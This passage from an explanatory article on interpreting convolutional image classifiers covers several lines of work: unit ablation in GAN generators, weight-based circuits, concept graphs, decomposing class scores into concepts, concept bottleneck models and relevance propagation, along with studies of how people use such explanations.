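Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop a selective unit, because the other weights were trained with that unit present. *Selectivity considered harmful* therefore adds a term to the training error that encourages or discourages class selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), follow-up work found that more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while less selectivity made them more robust to natural distortions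 of images. The 2023 paper's own experiments indicate that selectivity is important for learning early in training. A unit's role in the finished network may therefore differ from its role during training.

### Removing and adding objects

An image generator allows a more direct test, because a unit's effect is visible in the picture. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic images. A unit whose activation map matches the trees in the output might help to draw them, or it might only be active at the same time as the units that do. To find out which, they forced groups of units off by setting them to zero, and on by setting them to a fixed high value.

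A segmentation model then measured how much of each picture showed the object. If $x_{\text{on}}$ and $x_{\text{off}}$ are the pictures with a group of units $U$ on and off, and $s_c$ marks the pixels showing object $c$, the average causal effect is

$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb E\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big]-\mathbb E\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

The researchers divide this difference by the object's usual share of the pixels, so that effects on rare and common objects can be compared. If trees normally cover 20% of a picture, but 30% with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect is (0.30 − 0.05)/0.20 = 1.25.

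Bau and colleagues (2020) removed 20 units from a generator of outdoor church scenes, choosing those with the highest IoU for trees. This reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. The rest of the scene stayed realistic, and the generator filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. This experiment tests the labels more directly than the ski resort experiment did, because the labels determined which units to remove.

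The researchers also searched for the units with the largest average causal effect. Removing these eliminated more trees than removing the same number of units with the highest IoU, so some units that match trees contribute less to drawing them than others do. The generator of kitchens also sometimes drew large windows while its window unit was inactive, which shows that a single unit is not always necessary.

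The effect of removing a group of units depends on the scene. In pictures of conference rooms, removing 20 units erased most people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as chairs were in conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if the generator has learned that that kind of room always has one.

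Adding objects gave a similar result. The researchers switched on 20 door units at different places in the church scenes. On buildings, this often produced a door whose size and style suited the wall, especially where there was already a window. It had almost no effect in the sky or on a tree. Switching on the door units can therefore produce a door, but later layers combine their output with information about the surroundings, and a list of labelled units doesn't include those interactions.

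Ablation could also improve the generated images. The researchers took about ten minutes to find 20 units that were active in images with visible defects. Removing them lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 43.16 to 27.14. This distance measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. Removing 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17.

These results come from generators, and a classifier might use its units differently. A tree unit in a generator helps to produce the tree, whereas one in a classifier can only affect how later layers process a tree that is already in the photograph.

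### Statistical links and computed links

A hierarchy also needs links between its units, and those links need separate evidence. An edge in the explanatory graph shows only that two patterns keep a steady offset from each other, not that one helps produce the other.

Other methods that look for dependence instead of connections have the same problem. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes one that suppresses a neuron by changing the input and then measures the effect on other neurons. In one small hand-built network, each of its graphs had ten edges. Only four ran from a neuron to one it feeds directly, while two joined neurons in the same layer and four ran backwards from a later layer to an earlier one. The edges can describe which neurons vary together, but most of them can't be steps in the computation.

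In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took the links from the network's weights. They define a circuit as a group of features and the weights that connect them. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they describe a unit that detects cars using units for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. A small grid of weights connects each pair of units, with one weight for each relative position. Windows raise the car unit's activation most at the top of the grid, and wheels raise it most at the bottom.

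The grid resembles an edge in an explanatory graph, since both contain a relative position. A simplified example shows how they differ. Suppose one car unit has a weight of +1 for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, and −1 for windows at the bottom and wheels at the top. Another car unit has a weight of +1 for both parts in both places. Each part that is present has an activation of 1.

| Picture | Unit with position-dependent weights | Unit with equal weights |
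|---|---|---|
| Windows above wheels | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Wheels above windows | −1 − 1, so 0 after ReLU | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The two units have identical activations on photographs of upright cars, so an explanatory graph learned from these photographs would give both the same links to windows and wheels. A researcher would have to examine the weights, or test the units on a picture of an overturned car, to discover that only one of them requires the parts to be in the right order.

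InceptionV1 also appears to contain position-dependent weights for dogs. Olah and colleagues trace separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. The two pathways inhibit each other over several layers, and later units respond to both. The explanatory graph has no edges for inhibition because it only links patterns that occur together.

Weights can be hard to interpret because a large weight has no effect for a given image if the earlier unit is inactive, and many small weights can add up. Some connections in InceptionV1 also pass through an intermediate step with its own ReLU, which Olah and colleagues ignore when they combine the weights into one grid. As a strict check, they propose that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For curve detectors, they set the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the result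 behaved much like the original. *Zoom In* doesn't report a test of this kind for the car circuit.

The car circuit also shows why a clean hierarchy of labelled units may not exist. In the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 has no equally pure car unit and spreads the evidence for cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. A diagram with one label per unit would show "car" feeding into "dog", which makes little sense unless the reader knows about superposition. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 links. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) separates such mixtures with sparse autoencoders and reports examples of superposition across layers, but concludes that understanding the network at a larger scale will need more automation.

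No one appears to have tested the explanatory graph by intervention. Zhang and colleagues measured whether its nodes had consistent positions and could locate heads, but neither measurement shows whether the classifier uses the nodes. A direct test would be to set a filter to zero only where one node locates its pattern, then check whether the class score and the linked patterns change. Zeroing the same filter elsewhere on the animal would be a control.

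### Measuring links between concepts automatically

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* argues that graphs built from single filters miss superposition and lack meaningful edge weights. VCC's nodes are directions instead of units. The method divides 50 images of one class into regions with similar activations, then groups similar regions from different images. The average activation of each group becomes a concept.

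To link an earlier concept to a later one, the method extends the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues. It finds the direction $v$ that separates the earlier concept's regions from random images. It then checks whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer closer to the later concept, $q$. If $a$ is the earlier layer's activation for a region and $g(a)$ the resulting activation in the later layer, the sensitivity is

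$$S=-\nabla_a\lVert g(a)-q\rVert\cdot v$$

The minus sign makes $S$ positive when the distance shrinks. This matches the paper's description, although its printed formula omits the sign. The link's strength is the share of the later concept's regions where $S$ is positive. If the step helps in 45 of 50 regions, the strength is 0.9. As with the original method, this measures how often the earlier concept helps, not by how much.

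In a VGG-16's graph for tow trucks, the concepts for wheels and asphalt both feed into a concept for "wheel on the road". Across several networks, the number of concepts per class peaks at around 20 about a third of the way through the layers. It falls to about two by the end, usually one for the object and one for its background.

The researchers tested the concepts by subtracting them from the activations. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, so the concepts affect the output. Their evidence for the links is weaker. They calculated the average strength of the paths from each concept to the class, then showed the network only that concept's regions and added up the class scores. The two quantities were positively correlated. But this tests whole paths, not single links, and adding scores instead of averaging them favours concepts with more regions.

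*Granular Concept Circuits* returns to single units and measures links by ablation. For a given image, the method sets one unit to zero and records how much the activation of each unit in the next layer falls. It ignores increases and divides each drop by the total drop. If four units go from 8, 4, 2 and 1 to 5, 3, 2 and 2, the drops are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the scores are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.

To be linked, two units must have a high score and share more of their most activating images than is average for units in that layer. If 20 of the first unit's top 50 images are also among the second unit's top 50, the overlap is 0.4. The researchers added the overlap condition because ablation sometimes linked units with unrelated meanings. It makes the circuits easier to read, but it mixes a correlation into a causal measure and favours links between similar concepts. A wheel unit could be essential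 to a car unit and still fail the condition if its top images show mostly bicycles. Ignoring increases also excludes inhibition, which was central to the dog-head circuit.

Each circuit starts from a unit with an unusually high activation for the image and follows the links forward until there are none left. To test the circuits, the researchers removed all their units and measured the average class score, before softmax, for 100 ImageNet images:

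| Units removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Units in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Same number, outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain units that matter for these images, but this doesn't show that the links between them are correct. The circuits start from units that are among the most active for the image, while many randomly chosen units may be nearly inactive, so removing the random ones changes little. A fairer comparison would remove equally active units that the method had left out. The researchers also found that loosening the thresholds, which adds units to the circuits, changed the drop very little, so the test can't be used to determine where a circuit ends.

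The links were tested separately in the last block of ResNet-50. Removing links in order of strength lowered performance, and restoring them raised it. An older method by Rajaram and colleagues, which estimates links from gradients, gave slightly steeper curves. Ablation scores identify important links, but not necessarily better than the gradient estimate, which takes less computation. A test of one block also can't validate a circuit that runs through the whole network.

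Žukowska et al. (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, test the links themselves. They argue that earlier methods for vision identify important components without modelling the connections between them. Using vision transformers, they make a second version of each image in which another model has painted over the object. Links in the proposed circuit carry activations from the original image, and all other links carry activations from the altered one. If the network still gives the right answer, the circuit's links are sufficient for it. This measures faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output, more directly than removing units does.

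Circuits can also depend too much on the images used to find them. Žukowska et al. describe the search for circuits of neurons as brittle, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this by guaranteeing that a circuit keeps the same neurons after limited changes to the dataset.

Even a faithful link may not join a part to a whole. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines a circuit for Granny Smith apples. Between most pairs of layers, the strongest links join features with the most similar directions, so they mainly carry the same feature forward. Between layers 3 and 4, the links are weaker, and two earlier features seem to combine into a new one. In this circuit at least, most of the strongest links don't build new concepts, so a diagram that keeps only the strongest could leave out much of the hierarchy.

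## Why is neither method a short explanation of one prediction?

Someone who asks why Tiny VGG labelled a beach hut "lifeboat" expects an answer such as "because of the orange paint and the curved roof". Neither a list of labelled units nor an explanatory graph gives such an answer, because neither shows which of its many entries raised the "lifeboat" score, or by how much.

Qi and colleagues consider a list of named filters too long to serve as an explanation. They cite an analysis of the PASCAL VOC dataset which concluded that each class needs at least dozens of filters. In Bau and colleagues' experiment on ski resorts, it took 20 units to preserve most of the evidence for one class, which is also too many to list in a sentence.

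### What the labels and the graph leave out

In many networks, the last step is a weighted sum. If $a_i$ is the average activation of unit $i$ and $w_{k,i}$ is its weight for class $k$, the class score is

$$y_k=b_k+\sum_i w_{k,i}\,a_i$$

and unit $i$ contributes $w_{k,i}\,a_i$. Suppose a bed unit and a lamp unit both have an activation of 2, and their weights for "bedroom" are 3 and 0.1. The bed unit contributes 6 and the lamp unit 0.2. Network Dissection would give the two units the same labels if their weights were the other way round, because it looks only at activations.

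The labels also don't divide a score cleanly among concepts. In the AlexNet that MIT CSAIL followed through training, some concepts had several fifth-layer units, and 154 of the 256 units had no accepted label. If every unit contributed equally to a score, 60% of it would come from unlabelled units. A labelled unit can also be ambiguous for a particular photograph. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* shows a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids.

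The explanatory graph is further from a short explanation. For VGG-16, even the top 10% of its nodes for one photograph would be a list of about 6,100, most of them unnamed. Zhang and colleagues also learn the graph with an objective that doesn't include the class score. Randomizing the weights of every layer after the last convolution would make the network's predictions useless, but the procedure would still learn the same graph from the same random start.

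Neither group set out to explain single predictions, so this is more a limit on how their results can be used than a mistake. Network Dissection needs only one extra step to produce a short explanation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) use that step as a baseline in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. They multiply each unit's activation by its weight for the predicted class, rank the units by the result, and show the top few with their labels. Duplicate labels are easy to merge, since six lamp units that contribute 0.5 each could become one "lamp" entry with a contribution of 3. Units without a label remain a problem. Ranking the graph's nodes in a similar way would require knowing how each node's activation affects the class score, and a person would still have to work out what the top nodes show.

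### Splitting a score into concepts

Zhou and colleagues replace units with concept directions, which can combine many units. They took 660 objects and parts from Broden and trained a linear classifier for each, using the activations at single positions in the last convolutional layer. They then adjusted each classifier's weights to a standard length, which gives the concept's direction $q_c$. The next step is to write a class's weights as a sum of concept directions:

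$$w_k=s_1q_1+s_2q_2+\dots+s_nq_n+r$$

The remainder $r$, called the residual, is the part of the weights that the chosen concepts can't reproduce. The method adds one concept at a time, choosing the one that leaves the shortest residual. It allows only positive coefficients $s_i$, because the presence of a sofa is easier to understand as a reason than the absence of one. Multiplying both sides by a photograph's activations $a$ splits the class score into the same terms:

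$$w_k\cdot a=s_1(q_1\cdot a)+\dots+s_n(q_n\cdot a)+r\cdot a$$

Suppose a layer has four units, the weights for "living room" are (4, 5, 3, 2), and a photograph produces activations of (1, 0.5, 0.5, 1). The score is 4 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 10, ignoring the constant $b_k$. Suppose also that the directions for sofa, wall and table lie along the first three units and that no concept matches the fourth. The sofa then contributes 4, the wall 2.5, the table 1.5 and the residual 2.

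The method would choose the wall first, because it has the largest weight, but the sofa contributes most in this photograph because its activation is twice as high. The list of concepts is the same for every photograph of a class, but how much each concept contributes varies between photographs. Real concept directions are rarely perpendicular, so a concept's coefficient also depends on which other concepts are on the list.

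| Concepts named | Their contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 4 | 40% |
| Sofa and wall | 6.5 | 65% |
| Sofa, wall and table | 8 | 80% |

Three concepts account for 80% of the score, which would be a good short explanation. A fuller one may need many more concepts. If the residual consisted of ten more concepts worth 0.2 each, accounting for 90% of the score would take eight concepts, and accounting for all of it would take 13. The reader has to choose between a short list and a complete one, and the size of the residual shows how much the short list leaves out.

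However, a small residual can be the sum of large contributions that partly cancel, such as +7 for curtains and −5 for a bed. The explanation then omits the two largest influences on the score.

The percentages also don't show why one class scored higher than another. Suppose the same photograph scores 9 for "hotel room", made up of 4 for the sofa, 2.5 for the wall, 0.5 for the table and a residual of 2. The table alone accounts for the difference between the two classes, although it is the smallest of the three named contributions to "living room". Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave them unchanged, but it would lower the three concepts' share from 80% to 8/15, or 53%. To explain the choice between two classes, one could apply the same method to the difference between their weights.

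Real residuals are much larger than the one in this example. For a photograph that a network classified as a topiary garden, Zhou and colleagues report contributions of 21.0% for hedge, 7.6% for palm, 6.6% for tail, 5.7% for brush, 5.2% for sculpture, 4.5% for sheep and 3.4% for flower. These seven concepts account for 54% of the score, and the top three for 35%. The mean residual across a ResNet-50's scene classifications was 65.9%. At that rate, named concepts would contribute only 3.4 to a score of 10.

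They point out that a larger list of concepts might not solve this, because a network may use visual features that match no natural human concept. A larger list could also reduce the residual without improving the explanation. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so any 2,048 independent directions can reproduce any set of weights exactly if the coefficients can be negative. Requiring positive coefficients makes an exact fit harder. Comparing the concepts with the same number of random directions would show how much of the fit comes from the concepts' meaning.

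Each concept's name is only as reliable as its classifier. The classifiers' mean average precision, which is 1 when every true example ranks above every false one, was 0.625 for AlexNet and 0.804 for ResNet-50. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) learns the directions without labels and names them afterwards. In the networks tested, these directions were easier to interpret than the original units, but several can get the same name, which brings back the problem of duplicate labels.

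The method also produces a heat map for each concept by calculating the concept's contribution at every position before averaging. These maps and the residual's map add up to the class activation map, a heat map of the evidence for a class. The separate maps make a bright patch less ambiguous, since one can show a roof's contribution and another a window's. The method is straightforward if only a weighted sum follows the last convolutional layer. In other networks, each unit's effect on the score changes from image to image, so the method has to choose a new set of concepts for each one.

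An explanation that doesn't account for the whole score can still show that a network may have made a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. Zhou and colleagues found that a VGG-16 correctly identified a crosswalk partly because of a direction named "airplane", and a market partly because of one named "sofa". A ResNet-18 made the same two predictions using more relevant concepts.

### Compressing a layer into five features

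Qi and colleagues attach a smaller network to a layer of the trained one, without changing the original weights or using a fixed list of concepts. This explanation network compresses the layer into a few new features, and a weighted sum of those features has to reproduce the class score.

Reproducing the score is not enough, because a single feature equal to the score would do it perfectly and explain nothing. The features must therefore also contain enough information to rebuild part of the original layer. If $E(Z)$ is the list of features computed from the layer's activations $Z$, $v$ their weights and $\hat y$ the original score, training minimises

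$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(v\cdot E(Z^{(i)})-\hat y^{(i)}\big)^2+\frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S}\log(1+q\,Q_k)$$

plus terms that keep the weights small. Here $m$ is the number of training images, $S$ is the number of units in the layer, and $Q_k$ is the average error in rebuilding unit $k$. The constants $\beta$ and $q$ control how much the rebuilding matters.

The logarithm favours rebuilding some units well and leaving out the rest over rebuilding all of them badly. With $q=1$, an increase in a unit's error from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to its term, but an increase from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09. The units rebuilt well should be those that also help to predict the score.

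The researchers tested the method on a VGG-19 that distinguishes 200 bird species. They trained a separate explanation network for each species and compressed a layer of 4,096 units into five features. More than five brought no improvement, and some of the extra features got a weight of zero. They also tried Lasso, a standard method that picks a few of the original units and combines them in a weighted sum:

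| Method | Features used | Average error in the class score |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 8 | 3.70 |
| Lasso | 21 | 2.99 |
| Lasso | 68 | 1.84 |
| Lasso | 232 | 1.03 |
| Explanation network | 5 | 0.17 |

The scores usually lie between 0 and 50. The Lasso results cover 30 species, and the explanation network's results cover all 200. Even 232 original units reproduced the score less accurately than five new features did, which is direct evidence for the objection about length. However, the comparison favours the explanation network, because two more layers separate the 4,096 units from the class scores, and a weighted sum of units can't reproduce those layers exactly. Lasso also shrinks the weights of the units it keeps, which adds some error.

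When Qi and colleagues also replaced the original score of one class with the reconstructed one, the predicted species stayed the same for 99.99% of test images. The small error in the score is better evidence than this figure, because each species had only 8 to 10 test images of its own and 2,000 of other birds. If the figure covers all of these images, an explanation that never predicted the species would still agree with the network about 99.5% of the time.

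In a further test, the researchers blacked out everything outside the regions highlighted by heat maps of the five features, filled the gaps with an inpainting algorithm and ran the network again. Accuracy was 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for the original photographs and 67.4% when the regions came from a single heat map of the class score. The five maps therefore cover most of the information the network needs, although they may just cover more of the bird than the single map does.

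A person has to name the features by looking at their heat maps. In a scene classifier, one feature for "kitchen" marked cupboards and kitchenware, and another marked lamps. For "bedroom", one marked the bed and another marked rectangles in general. The features for birds were less specific. By a measure based on how evenly a feature's heat map spreads over labelled parts, each covered about 7 of the 15 parts, and the original 4,096 units were no more specific. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the Oregon State University team, explains that six of these parts are on the bird's small head, so a slightly blurred map easily covers several.

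A harder problem is that one feature can combine unrelated things. Suppose half of a species' photographs show a red patch, the other half show a striped wing, and either is enough for the network. A single feature that is active for both reproduces the score perfectly, and training does not discourage this. In the retrospective's example of downy woodpeckers, one feature marked the red spot on the male's head but a different area on females, which don't have the spot. The researchers say that such merging was common in their experiments. Compressing a layer can therefore create the same kind of mixture that the explanatory graph tries to separate.

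Five features for each of the 200 species also add up to 1,000 for the whole classifier. The explanation of one prediction is short only because it leaves out the features for the other 199 species. The layers that turn 4,096 activations into five features are another neural network, with intermediate layers of 800 and 100 units that nobody has explained.

### Training filters to represent one part

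Zhang and colleagues took a different approach after the explanatory graph. Instead of separating the parts mixed in a filter after training, they changed the training so that each filter would respond to only one part. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the change, and *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* developed it further. It requires no part labels. An extra term in the training error rewards a filter in a high layer for having either a single peak of activation or none at all:

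$$\text{Loss}_f=-\sum_{\mu}p(\mu)\sum_{x}p(x\mid\mu)\log\frac{p(x\mid\mu)}{p(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the filter's activation map and $\mu$ is either a possible location of the part or the part's absence. A 14 × 14 map gives 14 × 14 + 1 = 197 possibilities. The sum is the mutual information between map and location, which is high when each map clearly fits one possibility. The reasoning is that a shape repeated all over an animal is more likely to be a texture than a part.

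*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses such filters to explain individual scores. For any one photograph, the layers after the last convolution approximately compute a weighted sum of the filters' activations plus a constant, $y\approx g\cdot x+b$, because the photograph determines which ReLU functions let their input through. The weights $g$ show how fast the score changes with each filter's activation. A filter with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. Adding up the contributions of the filters assigned to each part gives a short statement of how much the head, tail or breast contributed to the score.

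The weights differ from photograph to photograph, so the researchers looked for patterns they shared. They began with a separate node for every training photograph of an animal and repeatedly merged nodes with similar weights, dropping filters that mattered little. In the resulting tree, nodes near the top describe reasons shared by many photographs, and each leaf describes a single photograph. The prediction for a standing bird might follow a branch that relies on the head, and the prediction for a flying bird might follow one that relies on the wings. This other kind of hierarchy sorts the network's predictions instead of arranging parts into larger parts.

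The tree makes the trade between brevity and completeness measurable. To see how well a node describes a photograph, the researchers compared its estimate of each filter's contribution with the contribution calculated for that photograph alone. They divided the smaller number by the larger, so an estimate of 2 for a true contribution of 3 would score 0.67. These are the averages for VGG-16 networks trained on the 30 ImageNet animals:

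| Level of the tree | Nodes at that level | Match with the photograph's own contributions | Accuracy of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% |
| 5 | 31.6 | 0.30 | 89.0% |
| 10 | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| 50 | 236.5 | 0.52 | 88.6% |
| 100 | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% |
| Leaves | One per photograph | 1.00 | 87.8% |

About five general reasons per animal are few enough to read, but they match the actual contributions poorly. Using hundreds of nodes improves the match, but that is too many for a summary. The match is perfect at the leaves only because each leaf stores its photograph's own weights.

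Accuracy is highest at the top of the tree, close to the original networks' 96.7%, even though the match is lowest there. So a tree can predict the class well and still describe the reasons badly. Zhang and colleagues say accuracy is lower further down the tree because the method looks for reasons shared by photographs of the animal and ignores other images. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* also notes that the tree was not designed for classification.

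The researchers checked the estimated contribution of a part by removing all the filters assigned to it and measuring how far the score fell. For birds, the estimates differed from this drop by an average of 1.3% of the whole score at the second level and 0.9% at the hundredth. These errors are small compared with the score but could be large compared with the contribution of a minor part. In an example from the paper, one head filter contributes 2.32% and one feet filter 0.72%.

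The method has several limitations. People assigned filters to parts by hand for the ImageNet animals. For birds, each filter was labelled with the nearest of four landmarks (breast, forehead, nape and tail), so a filter for feet would get one of these labels. The extra training term is incompatible with the skip connections of residual networks, which excludes many common architectures. The researchers also replaced the top convolutional layer, added another and retrained the network for one animal at a time. The tree explains this modified network, and the original may have made the same prediction for different reasons.

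### Making the network predict concepts first

A concept bottleneck model builds the short explanation into the network from the start. Its first part predicts concepts that people have chosen, and its second part predicts the class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) popularised the approach.

Suppose a bird classifier has weights of 4 for "red breast", 3 for "short beak" and −2 for "webbed feet". If the first part gives these concepts probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.8 + 2.7 − 0.2 = 3.3. There is no residual, because all the information reaches the class through the concepts. The explanation is then as short as the list of concepts, provided the second part is a simple weighted sum.

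A person can also correct the list. If a birdwatcher sees that the breast is red and changes 0.2 to 1, the score rises to 6.5. Network Dissection doesn't allow an equivalent correction, because changing the activation of a unit labelled "red" might also change whatever else the unit represents.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two ways to train such a network. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concepts and receives predicted probabilities only in use. In joint training, both parts learn together from the errors in the concepts and in the class. Joint training can adapt the concepts to the task, but this may weaken the explanation. If a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7 for "red breast" helps to identify a species for some unrelated reason, training can use that difference, and the number then no longer represents only how likely the bird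 is to have a red breast. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the training method and the architecture affect the accuracy of the concepts and classes and how well corrections work.

The main drawback is that people have to choose the concepts and label the training images with them. A useful feature that isn't on the list can't contribute to the prediction, so an incomplete list may cause classification errors, whereas incompleteness in a decomposed score appears as a residual. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists later versions that reduce these problems. Some apply concepts to a model after training, and others use language models to suggest and refine the concepts. Another handles interactions between concepts that a weighted sum would miss, though this makes the explanation harder to read. The approach can't explain an existing network unless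 the concepts are added after training.

### Tracing one score back through the layers

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) keeps both the original network and its hierarchy of layers. It builds on a method that starts with a class score and divides it among the units in each earlier layer. In the simplest version, a unit's share depends on how much it contributed to the activation of the units above it:

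$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i\,w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the share of the score, or relevance, that has reached unit $k$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and two inputs supply 3 and 1 of its activation, the inputs get 4.5 and 1.5.

Concept Relevance Propagation adds a condition to the backward pass. The analyst picks a unit, discards the relevance of the other units in its layer, and continues propagating relevance backwards. This shows which earlier units contributed to the score through the chosen one, and where in the image they did so. In one example, a VGG-16 has classified a photograph of a bee-eater, and the analyst picks a filter that responds to animals on branches. The earlier filters that activated it respond to feathers, threads or fur, and to horizontal structures. In other photographs, different earlier filters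 can activate the same filter.

This comes closer than either original method to a hierarchy that explains one prediction. An edge here estimates how much one unit contributed to another in this photograph, while an edge in the explanatory graph records a steady offset over many images. A person still chooses the names by looking at example images, so a polysemantic filter can get a misleading one.

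The diagram for the bee-eater is short because it shows only the two strongest influences on the chosen filter. Following two inputs per unit back through four layers would produce up to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 units. Dividing a unit's relevance among its inputs can also be unstable. If two inputs supply 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the formula gives them 30 and −29 times the unit's relevance. Practical versions change the formula to prevent this, so the explanation depends partly on the version used.

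### What people learn from the explanations

Zhou and colleagues showed online workers two explanations of the same scene classification, each with up to four heat maps, and asked which was more reasonable. For every network and pair of methods, at least 40 workers made 200 comparisons. On average, they preferred the split into concepts to single heat maps and to the ranked list of units labelled by Network Dissection. Some liked a single heat map because it was simpler, but most preferred the longer explanation.

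These judgements don't show that the preferred explanations are more accurate. One worker rejected an explanation because its features "are not attributes of a locker room", which is a judgement about locker rooms rather than the network. If a network uses an airplane direction to recognise crosswalks, an accurate explanation will look unreasonable.

In a second experiment, workers judged which of two networks seemed more reasonable when both had made the same prediction. Using the split into concepts, they could tell that a ResNet-50 was better than an AlexNet, a VGG-16 or a ResNet-18, and they correctly rated it about equal to a mirrored copy of itself. The concepts helped more than class activation maps, but at best slightly more than Grad-CAM.

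The Oregon State team tested whether explanations can teach people. Non-experts learned to distinguish five similar kinds of seagull, and seeing the explanation network's features raised their accuracy from 56% to 72%. The features didn't help with four categories of breast cancer cells, because participants who hadn't seen them soon did almost as well as the network. Success on such a task shows that the features are useful to people, but not that people understand the network.

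*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* recommends asking people to predict what the network will do. It warns against measuring trust because, in several of the team's studies, simple heat maps increased people's trust without improving their predictions, and sometimes made those predictions worse.

One reason is that a network may have several independent grounds for the same answer. In one study, researchers divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7 × 7 patches and searched for small sets of patches that preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence. For about 80% of the photographs, a fifth of the image or less was enough. About 30% had more than one such set, with at most one patch in common. If either the front of a school bus or its wheels are enough for the network to recognise it, "because of the front" is a short and accurate explanation, but it wrongly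 suggests that hiding the front would change the answer.

The team's structured attention graphs show several sufficient sets at once, and how the network's confidence changes when one or two patches are missing. Participants predicted how a network would respond to partly covered photographs. They were right 57% of the time without an explanation and 86% with these graphs. Ordinary heat maps made no significant difference, but the graphs took 70% longer to use.

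With an earlier version of the graphs, participants took 140% longer than with no explanation and did no better. They spent much of that time matching the covered photograph to the pictures in the graph. Interactive arrows that pointed out the most similar pictures raised accuracy from 66% to 86% and cut the time by 30%, so some of the difficulty of using a more complete explanation came from its layout rather than its length.
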